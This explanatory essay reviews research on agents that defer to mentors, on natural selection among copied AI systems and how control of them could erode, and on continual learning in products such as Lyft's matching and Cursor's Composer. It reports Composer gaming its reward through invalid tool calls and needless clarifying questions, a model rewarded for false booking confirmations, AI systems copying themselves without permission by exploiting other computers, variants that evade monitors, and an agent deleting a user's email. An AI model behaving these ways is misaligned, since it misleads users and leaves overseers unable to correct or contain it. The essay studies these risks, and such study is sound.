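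Kosoy describes an agent that can do better than its mentor and proves a limit on its regret. The proof assumes that the mentor never enters a trap and has at least a small fixed chance of taking the best action in any state. The agent keeps a list of possible worlds, each with a description of how the mentor would behave in it. It takes an action on its own only if the mentor might take that action in every world the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise it delegates to the mentor. Because the mentor's actions are all safe, the agent can search among them for the best one. Planning 10,000 times further ahead requires only about ten times as many delegations. But the proof covers only a finite list of worlds, each with a finite number of states, and real situations rarely repeat exactly.

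Plaut, Zhu and Russell drop that restriction. At each step their agent receives an input, then either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never observes the probability of disaster, because in real life people observe only whether a disaster happened. The researchers first prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks toward zero, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a disaster, even when the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

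As an example of their construction, suppose that an agent takes a million steps and can ask 1,000 questions. The range of inputs is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is safe there. The agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one, so in at least 9,000 sections it can only guess. The risk from the wrong action is 1 in 20,000 in the middle of a section, falls to zero at the edges, and averages 1 in 40,000. But the agent guesses wrongly about 450,000 times, and its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

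The theorem holds even if the agent knows every input in advance. It depends on the mentor's policy being allowed to be arbitrarily complicated, with a separate, unrelated answer for every section, and it does not cover mentors whose behaviour follows simpler rules.

### An algorithm that asks when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result with a simpler mentor, under two assumptions. The first is local generalization: advice for one situation remains nearly as good in a similar one. For inputs *x* and *x*′, using the mentor's action for *x*′ in situation *x* changes the chance of avoiding disaster by at most a constant *L* times the distance between them. The later paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues gives the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer, so advice about one applies to the other.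 If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the distance measure would have to treat the two as far apart.

The second assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless. Theorists measure the complexity of such a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are somewhat random. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the class must meet the stricter requirement of a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes the adversary can force.

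The algorithm works like this:

1. Replace the class of possible mentor policies with a finite set that approximates it, and give each policy in the set equal weight.
2. On a small, randomly chosen share of steps, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every policy that would have answered differently.
3. On the other steps, draw a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
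4. Before acting, look for earlier inputs on which the agent asked for help and the mentor chose that same action. If even the nearest is too far from the present input, ask the mentor, follow the answer and store it.
5. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The weights limit how often the agent differs from the mentor, and the distance check limits the harm when it does, since the mentor has already approved the same action somewhere nearby. Together they keep the total extra risk small. As the planned number of steps grows, the agent's chance of avoiding disaster approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls toward zero.

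The 2024 result covers only safety, not how much useful work the agent gets done. The 2025 paper adds reward, in worlds where an action can permanently change what is possible later. Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward for ever, the other leads to low reward for ever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. They measure regret by starting the agent and the mentor in the same state and comparing their total rewards. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, the agent's regret grows with every further step, even if it does the best it can from there.

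A revised version of the algorithm still succeeds under the same kinds of assumptions, and its average regret and rate of asking for help both fall to zero. The proof divides the agent's shortfall into two parts: the agent may take worse actions than the mentor would in the same state, or it may have reached worse states. An agent that can reliably avoid every kind of disaster that satisfies local generalization cannot do badly in either way. The researchers believe this is the first proof that an agent can earn high reward while becoming self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and dangerous environment without resets.

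The agent may have to ask a great many questions. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the proven upper limit on questions over *T* steps grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Leaving out constant factors, the limit for an agent that takes a million steps is a question on about 3% of them if *n* is 1, 53% if *n* is 10, and 93% if *n* is 100. An agent might need far fewer questions in practice. But a language model's inputs take thousands of numbers to describe, so the limit would allow it to ask on nearly every step.

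The researchers say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a full view of the current state and a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has. It also starts with no data, and they expect an initial data set would considerably reduce the number of questions.

### Golden Handcuffs

An agent can also recognise danger by keeping track of what it cannot rule out, without measuring distances. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that weights many models of the world by how well they fit its experience. It takes the most probable models until they cover, say, 95% of the total weight, and follows the policy whose worst case across those models is best. An untested plan usually goes badly in at least one plausible model, so the agent avoids it. The agent hands over to a mentor when the mentor looks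 likely to do considerably better than that worst case. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the first to cause any event from a very broad class, and its designers do not need to list the events they fear.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler way to achieve a similar effect. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's starting assumptions allow for a large loss, −*L*, that never actually occurs. In familiar situations, long experience leads the agent to consider the loss very improbable. In a new situation, that experience is a poor guide, so the loss remains plausible. An agent already receiving rewards close to 1 could therefore, by its own estimate, lose far more than it could gain by trying something new.

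Control passes to a mentor whenever the agent's predicted value, a weighted average of its future rewards, falls to −1 or below. If the agent assigns probability *q* to receiving −*L* from now on, its predicted value is at most

(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−*L*) = 1 − (*L* + 1)*q*,

which reaches −1 when *q* = 2/(*L* + 1). With *L* = 999, a 0.2% chance of the imagined loss is enough to make the agent hand over.

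An agent this cautious would learn little by itself, so it also sometimes hands control to a randomly chosen mentor for a period. At step *t* the chance of starting such a period is *t* to the power −1/3, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million. The periods gradually get longer, so the agent can see whether a mentor's approach produces good results later. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that over *T* steps, the agent's regret against its best mentor grows only slightly faster than *T* to the power 2/3. Ignoring constants, this bound allows the agent to do noticeably worse than its best mentor on about 10,000 of the first million steps.

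The safety result covers any event that a computer program can recognise from the record of past actions and observations. If *L* is large enough, the agent's own policy never triggers the event before a mentor has. The required *L* doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event, so the protection works best against disasters that a short program can recognise. A subtle disaster that needs a long program could require an astronomically large *L*, and a larger *L* makes the agent hand over to a mentor more often. The protection also weakens for events that have already happened several times, so the agent could pick up a mentor's bad habits.

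Ebtekar and Cohen list further limits. No computer can run the ideal agent exactly. The agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it would avoid a harmless achievement that no mentor could match. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

### How far the argument applies to real systems

The theorem about trying everything does not directly apply to any system on sale, because no company promises that its product will become optimal in every computable world. Tab explores by varying low-stakes code suggestions that a programmer can reject. The theorem also doesn't specify when the destruction it predicts would happen, so it could be billions of steps away.

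Even in theory, a sensible agent can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues discuss AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward given its starting assumptions but is not guaranteed to become optimal. In a simplified example, a safe action always gives half a point, and an untested one might give a full point, but only after some unknown date. The untested action is worth trying at the start. If it fails at step 100, however, the chance that it will ever give the full point has dropped to about 1%, and the agent does better to give it up for good, which the researchers think is reasonable. The theorem is best read as advice to designers not to seek a guarantee that an agent will become optimal.

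Prior knowledge replaces much of the remaining exploration. Kosoy observes that people already have the knowledge needed for any task a person can do, and that the difficulty is transferring it to the machine. Language models have made this transfer much easier. Their training text contains many accounts of deleted databases, so a model does not need to delete one to find out what happens. Operators can also rule out some actions in advance. But prior knowledge does not prevent every irreversible error. The OpenClaw agent began deleting its user's email after it lost an instruction to ask first, not as an experiment.

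That case also shows that the chance of survival falls with each risky step for any system, including one that never learns. A fixed system with a constant risk of 1 in 1,000 per step has almost no chance of lasting 10,000 steps. Suppose a learner has a risk of 1 in 100 for each of its first 100 steps and 1 in 10,000 for each step afterwards. Its chance of surviving the first 100 steps is only 37%, against 90% for the fixed system. The two systems' chances are equal by about step 1,100, and after 10,000 steps the learner's is about 14%, against 0.0045% for the fixed system. Irreversibility is thus an argument against dangerous exploration, but learning that quickly reduces risk can be worth some early danger. If even a 14% chance of survival is unacceptable, the operator should deploy neither system.

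Mentors are the weakest part of the remedy. The theorems assume that nothing changes while the agent waits for an answer, but a car on a motorway may have only a second or two to act. They also assume that the mentor is safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell compare the agent only with its mentor, so an agent that follows a careless mentor can satisfy their theorem and still cause a disaster. They suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe. Even a good mentor can take over too late, since the mentor inherits the situation that earlier actions created.

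A mentor in these theorems has an easier job than a person who approves an agent's plans, because the mentor only has to choose a safe action of their own. A user who approves a dot's purchase has to notice what is wrong with it. Cohen and Hutter warn that people may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even if they would never carry it out themselves. Products that ask for approval therefore do not automatically get the protection that the theorems describe.

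In many settings there will be no mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent might then learn caution from bad experiences that stop short of disaster, as a person who survives serious food poisoning becomes more careful about food. Their current model cannot represent this kind of learning.

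## The case for caution: natural selection among copies of AI systems

A population of AI systems can adapt even if none of its members learns, because some are copied more than others. If a company prevented every agent it sells from learning, the typical agent in use a year later could still behave differently from the typical agent it first released.

### How a population adapts when its members do not

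*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, sets out the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: members of a population differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring inherit the differences. Natural selection does not depend on DNA or require any member to change during its lifetime.

For AI agents, reproduction means copying. Suppose that 1% of a large population carry an extra line in their instructions that leads them to copy themselves 5% more often than the rest, and that every copy inherits the line. Each generation then multiplies the ratio of carriers to other agents by 1.05. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, so after *n* generations it is

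*r* = 1.05ⁿ ÷ 99,

and the carriers' share of the population is *r* ÷ (1 + *r*). The last column below adds an assumption, that carriers break some safety rule on 10% of their tasks and other agents on 0.1%.

| Generations | Carriers' share | Tasks on which an average agent breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 57% | 5.7% |
| 200 | 99.4% | 9.9% |

After 100 generations, the population breaks the rule almost thirty times as often, even though every lineage behaves exactly as it did on the first day and retesting any agent would give the same result as before. Cadotte (2026) shows in *Evolutionary AI Control* that selection can in this way carry a population past a limit that an evaluator has certified. The thirtyfold figure ignores luck, which eliminates most new variants while they are still rare. A hundred human generations take about 2,500 years,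 but agents that copied themselves hourly would reach that number in just over four days.

*Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Richards, 2026) describes a small experiment in which selection produced useful behaviour from random programs. The programs were 32 bytes long, and they mutated and interacted in pairs. Programs that copied themselves appeared without anyone writing them. Programs that evaluated a polynomial correctly got more chances to interact, and this ability evolved alongside copying. When Richards added "metabolic constraints", programs more often evolved to stop early during scoring but keep running during interactions, when they could copy themselves. This difference evolved even though the programs are far too simple to have intentions.

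### From Hendrycks to "evolvable AI"

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, applied this reasoning to advanced AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He described many agents, made by competing developers, under a selection pressure that could create risk without any particular flaw in their training. Earlier accounts of AI risk tended to imagine one powerful system in a leading laboratory that went wrong because of such a flaw, a mechanism Hendrycks thought too fragile.

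As Boudry and Friederich summarise the argument, AI systems vary, developers copy some features and drop others, and some systems do better than their rivals, so Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold. In nature, selection usually produces selfish organisms, meaning ones that promote their own survival and spread at others' expense. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, for example among relatives or where favours are returned. Hendrycks doubts that those circumstances would hold between people and much more capable AI systems, so he expects the most selfish systems to win.

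The evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels took up this idea in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They call an AI system evolvable if its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection favors whatever helps a variant persist and spread in an open environment, and human control erodes.

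Their evidence about the second scenario comes partly from artificial life. In Tierra, a program that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago, self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and used their neighbours' code instead. Hosts became resistant, new parasites exploited the old ones, and cheats invaded groups that had begun to cooperate. Tierra supports the claim that selfish copying can emerge without anyone designing it, although its programs could do little other than copy.

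The authors also doubt that breeders can stay in control. Farmers selected cows for milk and maize for large cobs, traits that don't help either one escape, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might help them escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that danger does not require great intelligence, citing the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals.

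Software could also evolve faster than organisms do. An agent can pass on what it has learned, which biologists call Lamarckian inheritance. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) considers Lamarckian evolution alongside Darwinian and agent-directed evolution. An agent can also copy working code from unrelated programs, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other species.

Their case for central control of replication is that imperfect control can favour the agents it is worst at catching, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. If monitors in the example above delete 6% of the carriers each generation, the ratio of carriers to others changes by a factor of 1.05 × 0.94 = 0.987, and the carriers slowly disappear. But if the monitors catch only 2% of a better-hidden variant, its factor is 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029, and it spreads.

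According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the authors want human control of AI reproduction to be centralised, absolute and complete. They propose more ordinary measures: human approval before an agent deploys or hosts itself, routine tests for deception, and records of the origins of adapters and merged models. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that modify a model, and the authors would treat them as genetic material. Absolute control is already impossible for models whose weights anyone can download, so for those models the proposals could at best limit what hosting services allow.

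The paper's claims about the present are more cautious than its claims about the future. According to The Brighter Side of News, it says that known agents cannot fully replicate themselves, that open-ended self-improvement is mostly confined to sandboxes under human oversight, and that people still maintain the systems. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), a commentary on the paper, says that current AI already meets the basic conditions for evolution but reports no evidence yet of a transition comparable to the origin of DNA or multicellular life.

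### The reply that humans still do the selecting

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They point out that dog breeding also meets them and has produced many obedient animals. People often kill dogs that attack humans, or stop them from breeding, so selection works against aggression. To predict how a population will behave, we need to know who controls its reproduction. A population is domesticated while people control its reproduction, and becomes feral when it escapes their control and blind selection takes over.

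Critics think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two different senses. His argument starts from a minimal definition that includes breeding, but its conclusion about selfishness requires blind selection. People designed GPT-5; it did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies of itself. People can also discard a system that seems deceitful or power-seeking.

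This is a good objection to the claim that selection must produce selfish AI. It does not show that selection by people produces safe AI, and the two philosophers say so. AI weapons that an army bred to be lethal would count as domesticated, because the army would completely control their reproduction.

Boudry answered the April paper in *Domesticated, not feral*, a July 2026 commentary in the same journal. It condenses his longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which examines one of the April paper's main examples, the Darwin Gödel Machine. This research system picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, tests it and keeps promising results as possible parents of later versions. The April paper treats the system as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that which agents reproduce depends largely on their scores on two sets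 of coding problems, both chosen by people.

Müller and colleagues had anticipated part of this, arguing that when anyone can copy and modify a model, hobbyists, platforms and criminals all select for different things, which looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry compares these groups to the thousands of farmers who bred medieval crops without a central plan. He also thinks their conflicting preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type. If a platform selects for addictive chatbots, he blames the platform's wish for profit, as he would blame a tobacco company for its cigarettes.

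He is probably right about the blame, but that does little to help an operator who worries about harm. Charles Darwin recognised a middle category, unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like and gradually change a breed without meaning to. Boudry and Friederich also describe it. The market for AI agents could easily work the same way, with customers choosing agents deliberately but spreading a trait that none of them chose.

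Boudry's comparison with chess programs is weaker, because a chess program can only choose moves. These programs remain easy to control even though developers have made them far stronger than any grandmaster, but their extra skill gives them no new way to affect anything outside the game. An agent that becomes better at writing code and operating computers also improves the skills it would need to escape, whether or not it has any tendency to try.

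### The authors' answer and Boudry's second reply

The original authors, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), answered in July in *Reply to Boudry*. They argue first that where the possible harm includes the collapse of society, regulators should plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. They add that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find, and that deception gives a system leverage over the people who select it. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers.

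In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution can do harm too, as when countries burned more fossil fuel because they feared nuclear power. He also notes that dog breeders successfully selected for outward behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. This answers the worry that we don't understand what produces a system's behaviour better than it answers the worry about rare failures. A fault in a widely copied model is present in every copy, so it could harm many more people than one vicious dog in ten thousand.

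In biology, a deceptive trait spreads because it helps its carriers reproduce. Boudry says that deception gives a deployed language model no such advantage, because the model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This is too strong where people's ratings decide which versions survive. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, simulated users rewarded false booking confirmations, and an operator who kept whichever version got better ratings would be selecting for them. This could happen even if the model had no interest in its own survival. Boudry's best counterargument is that laboratories retrain models when they notice deception, but this doesn't correct deception that they miss.

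The self-copying experiments show less than their prominence in the reply suggests. Müller and colleagues concede that the ability to self-copy did not evolve, but argue that it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. For natural selection to occur, the copies would also have to differ in ways that their own copies inherit, and those differences would have to affect which copies last.

Both sides would ban releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. They disagree more about how soon such agents could exist and how bad it would be if some escaped. Boudry expects that feral AI would be very hard to eradicate, but that defenders would keep it in check, as they have with computer viruses for decades. His earlier paper undermines this comparison, because it classes most computer viruses as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution, with copying but no source of variation. Some viruses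 alter their own code, but an agent able to rewrite itself could vary in far more useful ways. The history of viruses is therefore little evidence of how an arms race with such agents would go.

### Ellen's claim that control must fail

Remmelt Ellen, in *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*, makes the much stronger claim that no method of control could keep fully autonomous AI from eventually causing human extinction. Ellen uses "fully autonomous AI" to mean a system that sustains itself without people and includes the mines, power stations and factories that supply its hardware.

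1. Hardware wears out, so the system has to keep making and replacing its parts.
2. The parts hold many variants of code, a term that for Ellen includes the physical arrangement of the chips. Some variants do better than others at getting the hardware that holds them repaired and rebuilt.
3. Those variants become more common. This is true even of a single centralised system, because it consists of many replaceable parts.
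4. Machines and people need different surroundings, so selection favours variants that change the world to suit machines.
5. A controller would have to predict and correct these effects, but it can track only a tiny fraction of them. It would also have to keep learning, and so would need a controller of its own.

The first three steps are plausible. Ellen argues that anyone who denies them must assume that not one of quadrillions of variants ever gains the slightest advantage. But an advantage for some variants does not prove that control must fail. In the earlier example, carriers copied themselves 5% more often in every generation and still declined once monitors deleted 6% of them. Control fails if variants that evade it appear and spread faster than the controller adapts. Ellen accepts that the question is whether the control available exceeds the control required. Answering it requires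 estimates of how fast such variants appear and spread and how fast the controller adapts, but Ellen leaves even the rate calculations for the post's timeline to others.

Ellen also rejects models with a fixed advantage, such as 5%, because a variant's advantage can depend on circumstances. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause disease, and the protection is worthless where there is no malaria. The point is correct, but changing conditions could either suddenly help a dangerous variant or stop one from accumulating.

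Living bodies show that control can coexist with selection pressure. A cell that divides faster than its neighbours leaves more descendants, yet most bodies restrain their cells for decades, though cancer shows how that restraint can fail. Cadotte draws on this comparison to prove that limits on reproduction can survive inheritance and selection under certain conditions. One result caps the expected total harm from a population whose agents create successors, provided that the growth of the authorised population, the rate at which unauthorised copies escape and the harm each escape adds are all limited. The theorem does not establish whether a real system meets those conditions, but it does show that selection alone does not rule out control.

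Ellen responds to the comparison with bodies by arguing that evolution maintains an immune system because it helps its owner reproduce, but gradually removes safeguards that people impose on machines because they slow the machines' reproduction. This would be a serious problem if machines built and powered themselves. But as long as people supply the chips and electricity and choose which systems receive them, safe behaviour can help a system get copied. Ellen's argument therefore applies most directly to a world in which people have already lost the control that Boudry says they still have.

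### Who decides which copies persist

The dispute is largely about who decides which copies persist, and calling the systems "domesticated" cannot settle it. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species arose from a wider range of relationships than human control, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. House cats are a familiar hard case because most choose their own mates.

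Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose criteria that an auditor could check: whether a deployed system can start new instances by itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in later versions, whether it has ways of varying them, whether a pressure such as engagement or market success favours certain variants, and whether it can act through browsers, cloud services or robots. Cursor's Composer has several of these properties, because each version inherits the last one's weights and retraining changes them in response to users. But Cursor decides which checkpoint goes to users, so it could end the series at any time.

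They would also require developers to keep lineage records, to sign each variant so that they can revoke it, and to forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves unsupervised. These rules address a system's capacity to evolve. To show that evolution had begun without human control, Cadotte notes, researchers would also need evidence that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants.

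A practical way to test whether people still decide which variants survive is to order one withdrawn and count the remaining copies. If the count falls to zero and stays there, people still have that control. They have lost it if unapproved copies keep appearing after the order and the survivors share an inherited trait that helps them avoid removal. A single escaped agent would be a security failure, but it would not be enough to show that people had lost control over which variants survive.

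A count of unauthorised agents has to include new arrivals as well as survivors. In one of Cadotte's counterexamples, every unauthorised lineage dies out, yet the number of unauthorised agents grows without limit because an expanding authorised population keeps producing more. Suppose that 1,000 authorised agents double every generation, that each generation they produce new unauthorised copies equal to 1% of their number, and that monitoring limits each unauthorised copy to half a successor on average. After ten generations there are about 6,800 unauthorised agents. An operator who followed any one lineage would see it die out and could miss this growth. The remedy would be to stop the authorised agents from producing unauthorised copies.

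Withdrawal orders are less useful for detecting unconscious selection, because the customers who keep and copy agents are people who could stop at any time. A better sign is a trait that spreads even though those customers say they don't want it. If businesses say they want accurate reports, but audits find more false reports among the agents they renew than among those they drop, then the businesses are favoring false reporting without intending to.

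## The case for learning throughout deployment

Behdin and colleagues worry that a system that stops learning after release will get worse at its job as the world changes, whereas the arguments for caution treat change in the system as the danger. They make their case in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, about a setting they call measurable deployment, in which a system lacks the capacity, time or data to find the best possible policy but still receives a feedback signal that shows how well it is doing. They think its operator should let it learn from that signal for as long as it runs.

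### A world too big to master

The case for learning throughout deployment starts from the Big World Hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out in 2024. It holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, so no agent can store the right response to every situation. Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward by trial and error. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he supports the hypothesis by pointing out that the world contains many other agents. An agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and it does best with ones that suit the part of the world it is in now. For example, a courier who can remember only one city's streets does better to learn the new streets after moving than to memorize a rough map of the whole country.

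*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) argues that a bigger model would not remove the problem, because an agent is part of its environment and so faces limits whatever its capacity. The paper also reports that deep nonlinear networks, the kind behind most current AI, struggle to keep adapting. Its results support the need for continual learning but cast doubt on the networks usually used for it.

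The hypothesis explains why every fixed policy is imperfect in a complex world, but not how much the imperfection costs. That depends on how the surroundings change, and Behdin and colleagues list four ways:

1. The system changes them by acting, as Lyft's does with every match.
2. Outside forces change them, such as seasons, worn hardware and new laws.
3. People change the goal, for example by revising a safety rule or deciding that cost now matters more than speed.
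4. Something happens that training never covered, such as a huge concert, or a rare and very large loss that the system had treated as impossible.

Worn hardware is the clearest case for learning during deployment, because the goal stays the same and every action gives evidence about the wear. The other cases are weaker. When people change the goal, the old feedback signal keeps rewarding the old behaviour until somebody replaces it. A system can learn from a rare disaster only after one happens, which is too late if the error is irreversible. When a system changes its own surroundings, learning can reinforce the change, as it did for the bank whose forecasts came true partly because it acted on them.

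### Problems whose best agents never stop learning

Behdin and colleagues take their central definition from David Abel and colleagues (2023), in which a reinforcement learning problem is continual if the best agents never stop learning. Applying this definition requires choosing the set of policies that the agent could adopt and the learning rule it uses to pick a policy from that set based on everything that has happened so far. An agent stops learning when it settles on one policy for good.

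In a tiny neural network with 64 adjustable numbers, each setting of the numbers is a policy. Training changes the numbers a little after each error, by an amount that depends on a "step size". If an engineer shrinks the step size to zero, the agent settles on whatever policy it has reached, but an agent that keeps tuning its own step size and never lets it reach zero goes on searching. Settling is fine if a perfect policy exists and the agent can find it, as with draughts. Otherwise, a better policy may always be available for the next stretch of experience. Continual learning can help even in a world that never changes, if the agent sees only part of it. Behdin and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver that supports this.

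"Best" here means best on a chosen measure of performance. If that measure leaves out some kind of harm, the best agent may be one that no sensible operator would deploy.

The definition also covers much of what companies already do. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate learning rule, which can count as continual learning if the system itself triggers the updates. Their disagreement with ordinary practice is therefore mostly about who decides when a system changes. If the system decides, the operator loses the chance to refuse a bad update.

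### The rusting pendulum

To show how performance can suffer when an agent stops learning, Behdin and colleagues simulated a rod that hangs from a hinge. An agent applies one of seven turning forces at each step, trying to swing the rod upright and keep it there. It loses points mainly for being away from upright, with smaller penalties for speed and effort. The researchers then added rust, a drag on the hinge equal to the rod's speed times a number *b* that grows roughly with the square of time.

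One agent learned throughout a run of 250,000 steps, with no resets. The researchers saved its policy every 30,000 steps and ran the saved versions without further learning to compare them with the agent. On an ordinary pendulum, the saved policies did as well as the learning agent once it had found a good solution. On one with a rusting hinge, they fell behind because they had never learned to apply the larger forces needed as the hinge stiffened. The pattern was the same across 30 runs.

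Because the rust accelerates, a fixed retraining schedule gets worse with time. If *b* grows exactly with the square of time, the hinge gains five times as much drag between steps 210,000 and 240,000 as between steps 30,000 and 60,000. A schedule that seemed adequate in the first month could be badly inadequate by the eighth.

The experiment illustrates the argument fairly well but is weak evidence about uncontrolled environments. The reward is exact, nobody tampers with it, and a rod that falls can be swung up again. Continued learning therefore has almost no downside, even though performance suffers greatly without it. Saving the policy more often would presumably narrow the gap too, which is close to what Cursor does with its models.

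### Evidence from commercial systems

Behdin and colleagues rely more on commercial products than on control tasks such as the pendulum. Their main examples are Cursor Tab and Lyft's ride matching. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes the Lyft system. Cursor has since applied a similar method to Composer.

| System | What the company compared | Result |
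|---|---|---|
| Lyft matching | Live learning, switched on and off for a month in 2021 | Share of requests with no available driver down 13%; rider cancellations down 3%; five-star ratings up 1%; estimated extra revenue above $30 million a year |
| Cursor Tab | New model and previous model | 21% fewer suggestions; acceptance rate 28% higher |
| Composer 1.5 | Versions in an A/B test | Edits that stay in the code up 2.28%; dissatisfied follow-up messages down 3.13%; delay down 10.3% |

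These gains from real users show that usage data can improve a product. They are much weaker evidence on whether the learning has to be continuous, because none of the companies compared a system that kept learning with a copy that had learned from the same live data and then stopped.

### Lyft's driver values

Every few seconds, Lyft's software gathers the waiting riders and free drivers and chooses the set of matches with the highest total value. The learning system supplies those values by estimating how much a free driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. Azagirre and colleagues give the example of two drivers who start in Oakland at 7 a.m. One earns $300 and the other $150, so the value of being there at that time is the average, $225.

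Leaving out cancellations and the discount for later earnings, the value of a trip is

fare + value of being at the destination − value of being here.

Suppose the software estimates that a driver in Oakland can expect to earn $225. A $45 trip to San Francisco, where the driver can expect another $200, is worth 45 + 200 − 225 = $20. A $50 trip to a quiet suburb, where the driver can expect only $160, is worth −$15, so the software chooses the $45 trip. It then moves its estimate for Oakland part of the way towards that trip's total of $245. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises from $225 to $227. In Miami, the estimates climbed on New Year's Eve, when demand rose and drivers were scarce, and returned to normal within the week.

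Using the new method for half of Lyft's riders would have moved drivers around for the other half too, so the company instead switched it on and off for everyone in a region at once. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after each switch, so each test period had to last more than four hours.

Lyft compared its new method with matching that did not consider where a trip would leave the driver. The new method both considered this and updated its estimates live. Other ride services had already deployed systems that look ahead using values learned from past data and then held fixed for, say, a week. Lyft's published comparison does not include such a system, so Behdin and colleagues go too far in crediting the gains to live adaptation.

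Lyft also limited the learner to estimating values, while a separate program chooses the matches. Azagirre and colleagues decided against deep learning because it was not transparent enough for such a critical real-time system. Even so, an early version missed some complications of the market and recommended poor matches in a fair number of cases. In 2023 they wrote that live reinforcement learning was still mostly confined to games, simulations and "relatively low-risk applications".

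### Cursor's Tab and Composer

Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues release a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours, after roughly 25 to 33 million requests. They release so often because their training method works only on actions chosen by the model being trained. Each update makes the old data stale, so they have to release the new model to collect more. The short cycle is therefore not evidence that programmers' habits change every two hours.

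Tab's new model makes 79% as many suggestions as the old one, and programmers accept them at 1.28 times the old rate. Given the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, the new model would therefore have only about 1% more of them accepted. It mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is still useful to programmers who are trying to concentrate.

Composer's training exposed two cases of reward hacking, in which a system raises its feedback signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. One involved the tool calls Composer has to make, for example to read a file or run a command. Jackson and colleagues originally threw out any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Tab can similarly earn zero by staying silent when a suggestion would probably fail, but its designers intended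 that. The team fixed the problem in Composer by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the other, subtler hack, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it did not write. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking too many, and without a fix the model would have edited less and less. The team noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and changed the reward.

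Jackson and colleagues accept that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk, since the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects and scores data. But they argue that the hacking is also harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Real users complain when their work isn't done, which alerts the company to each hack much as a bug report would.

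This is plausible for hacks that annoy people, as needless questions do, although the team credits a chart of edit rates with catching those and does not say how it found the broken tool calls. The argument fails for hacks that people like, such as the false booking confirmations in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, which would have produced no bug report. Jackson and colleagues themselves say that a higher score means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. The needless questions and broken tool calls both happened because the reward did not capture that.

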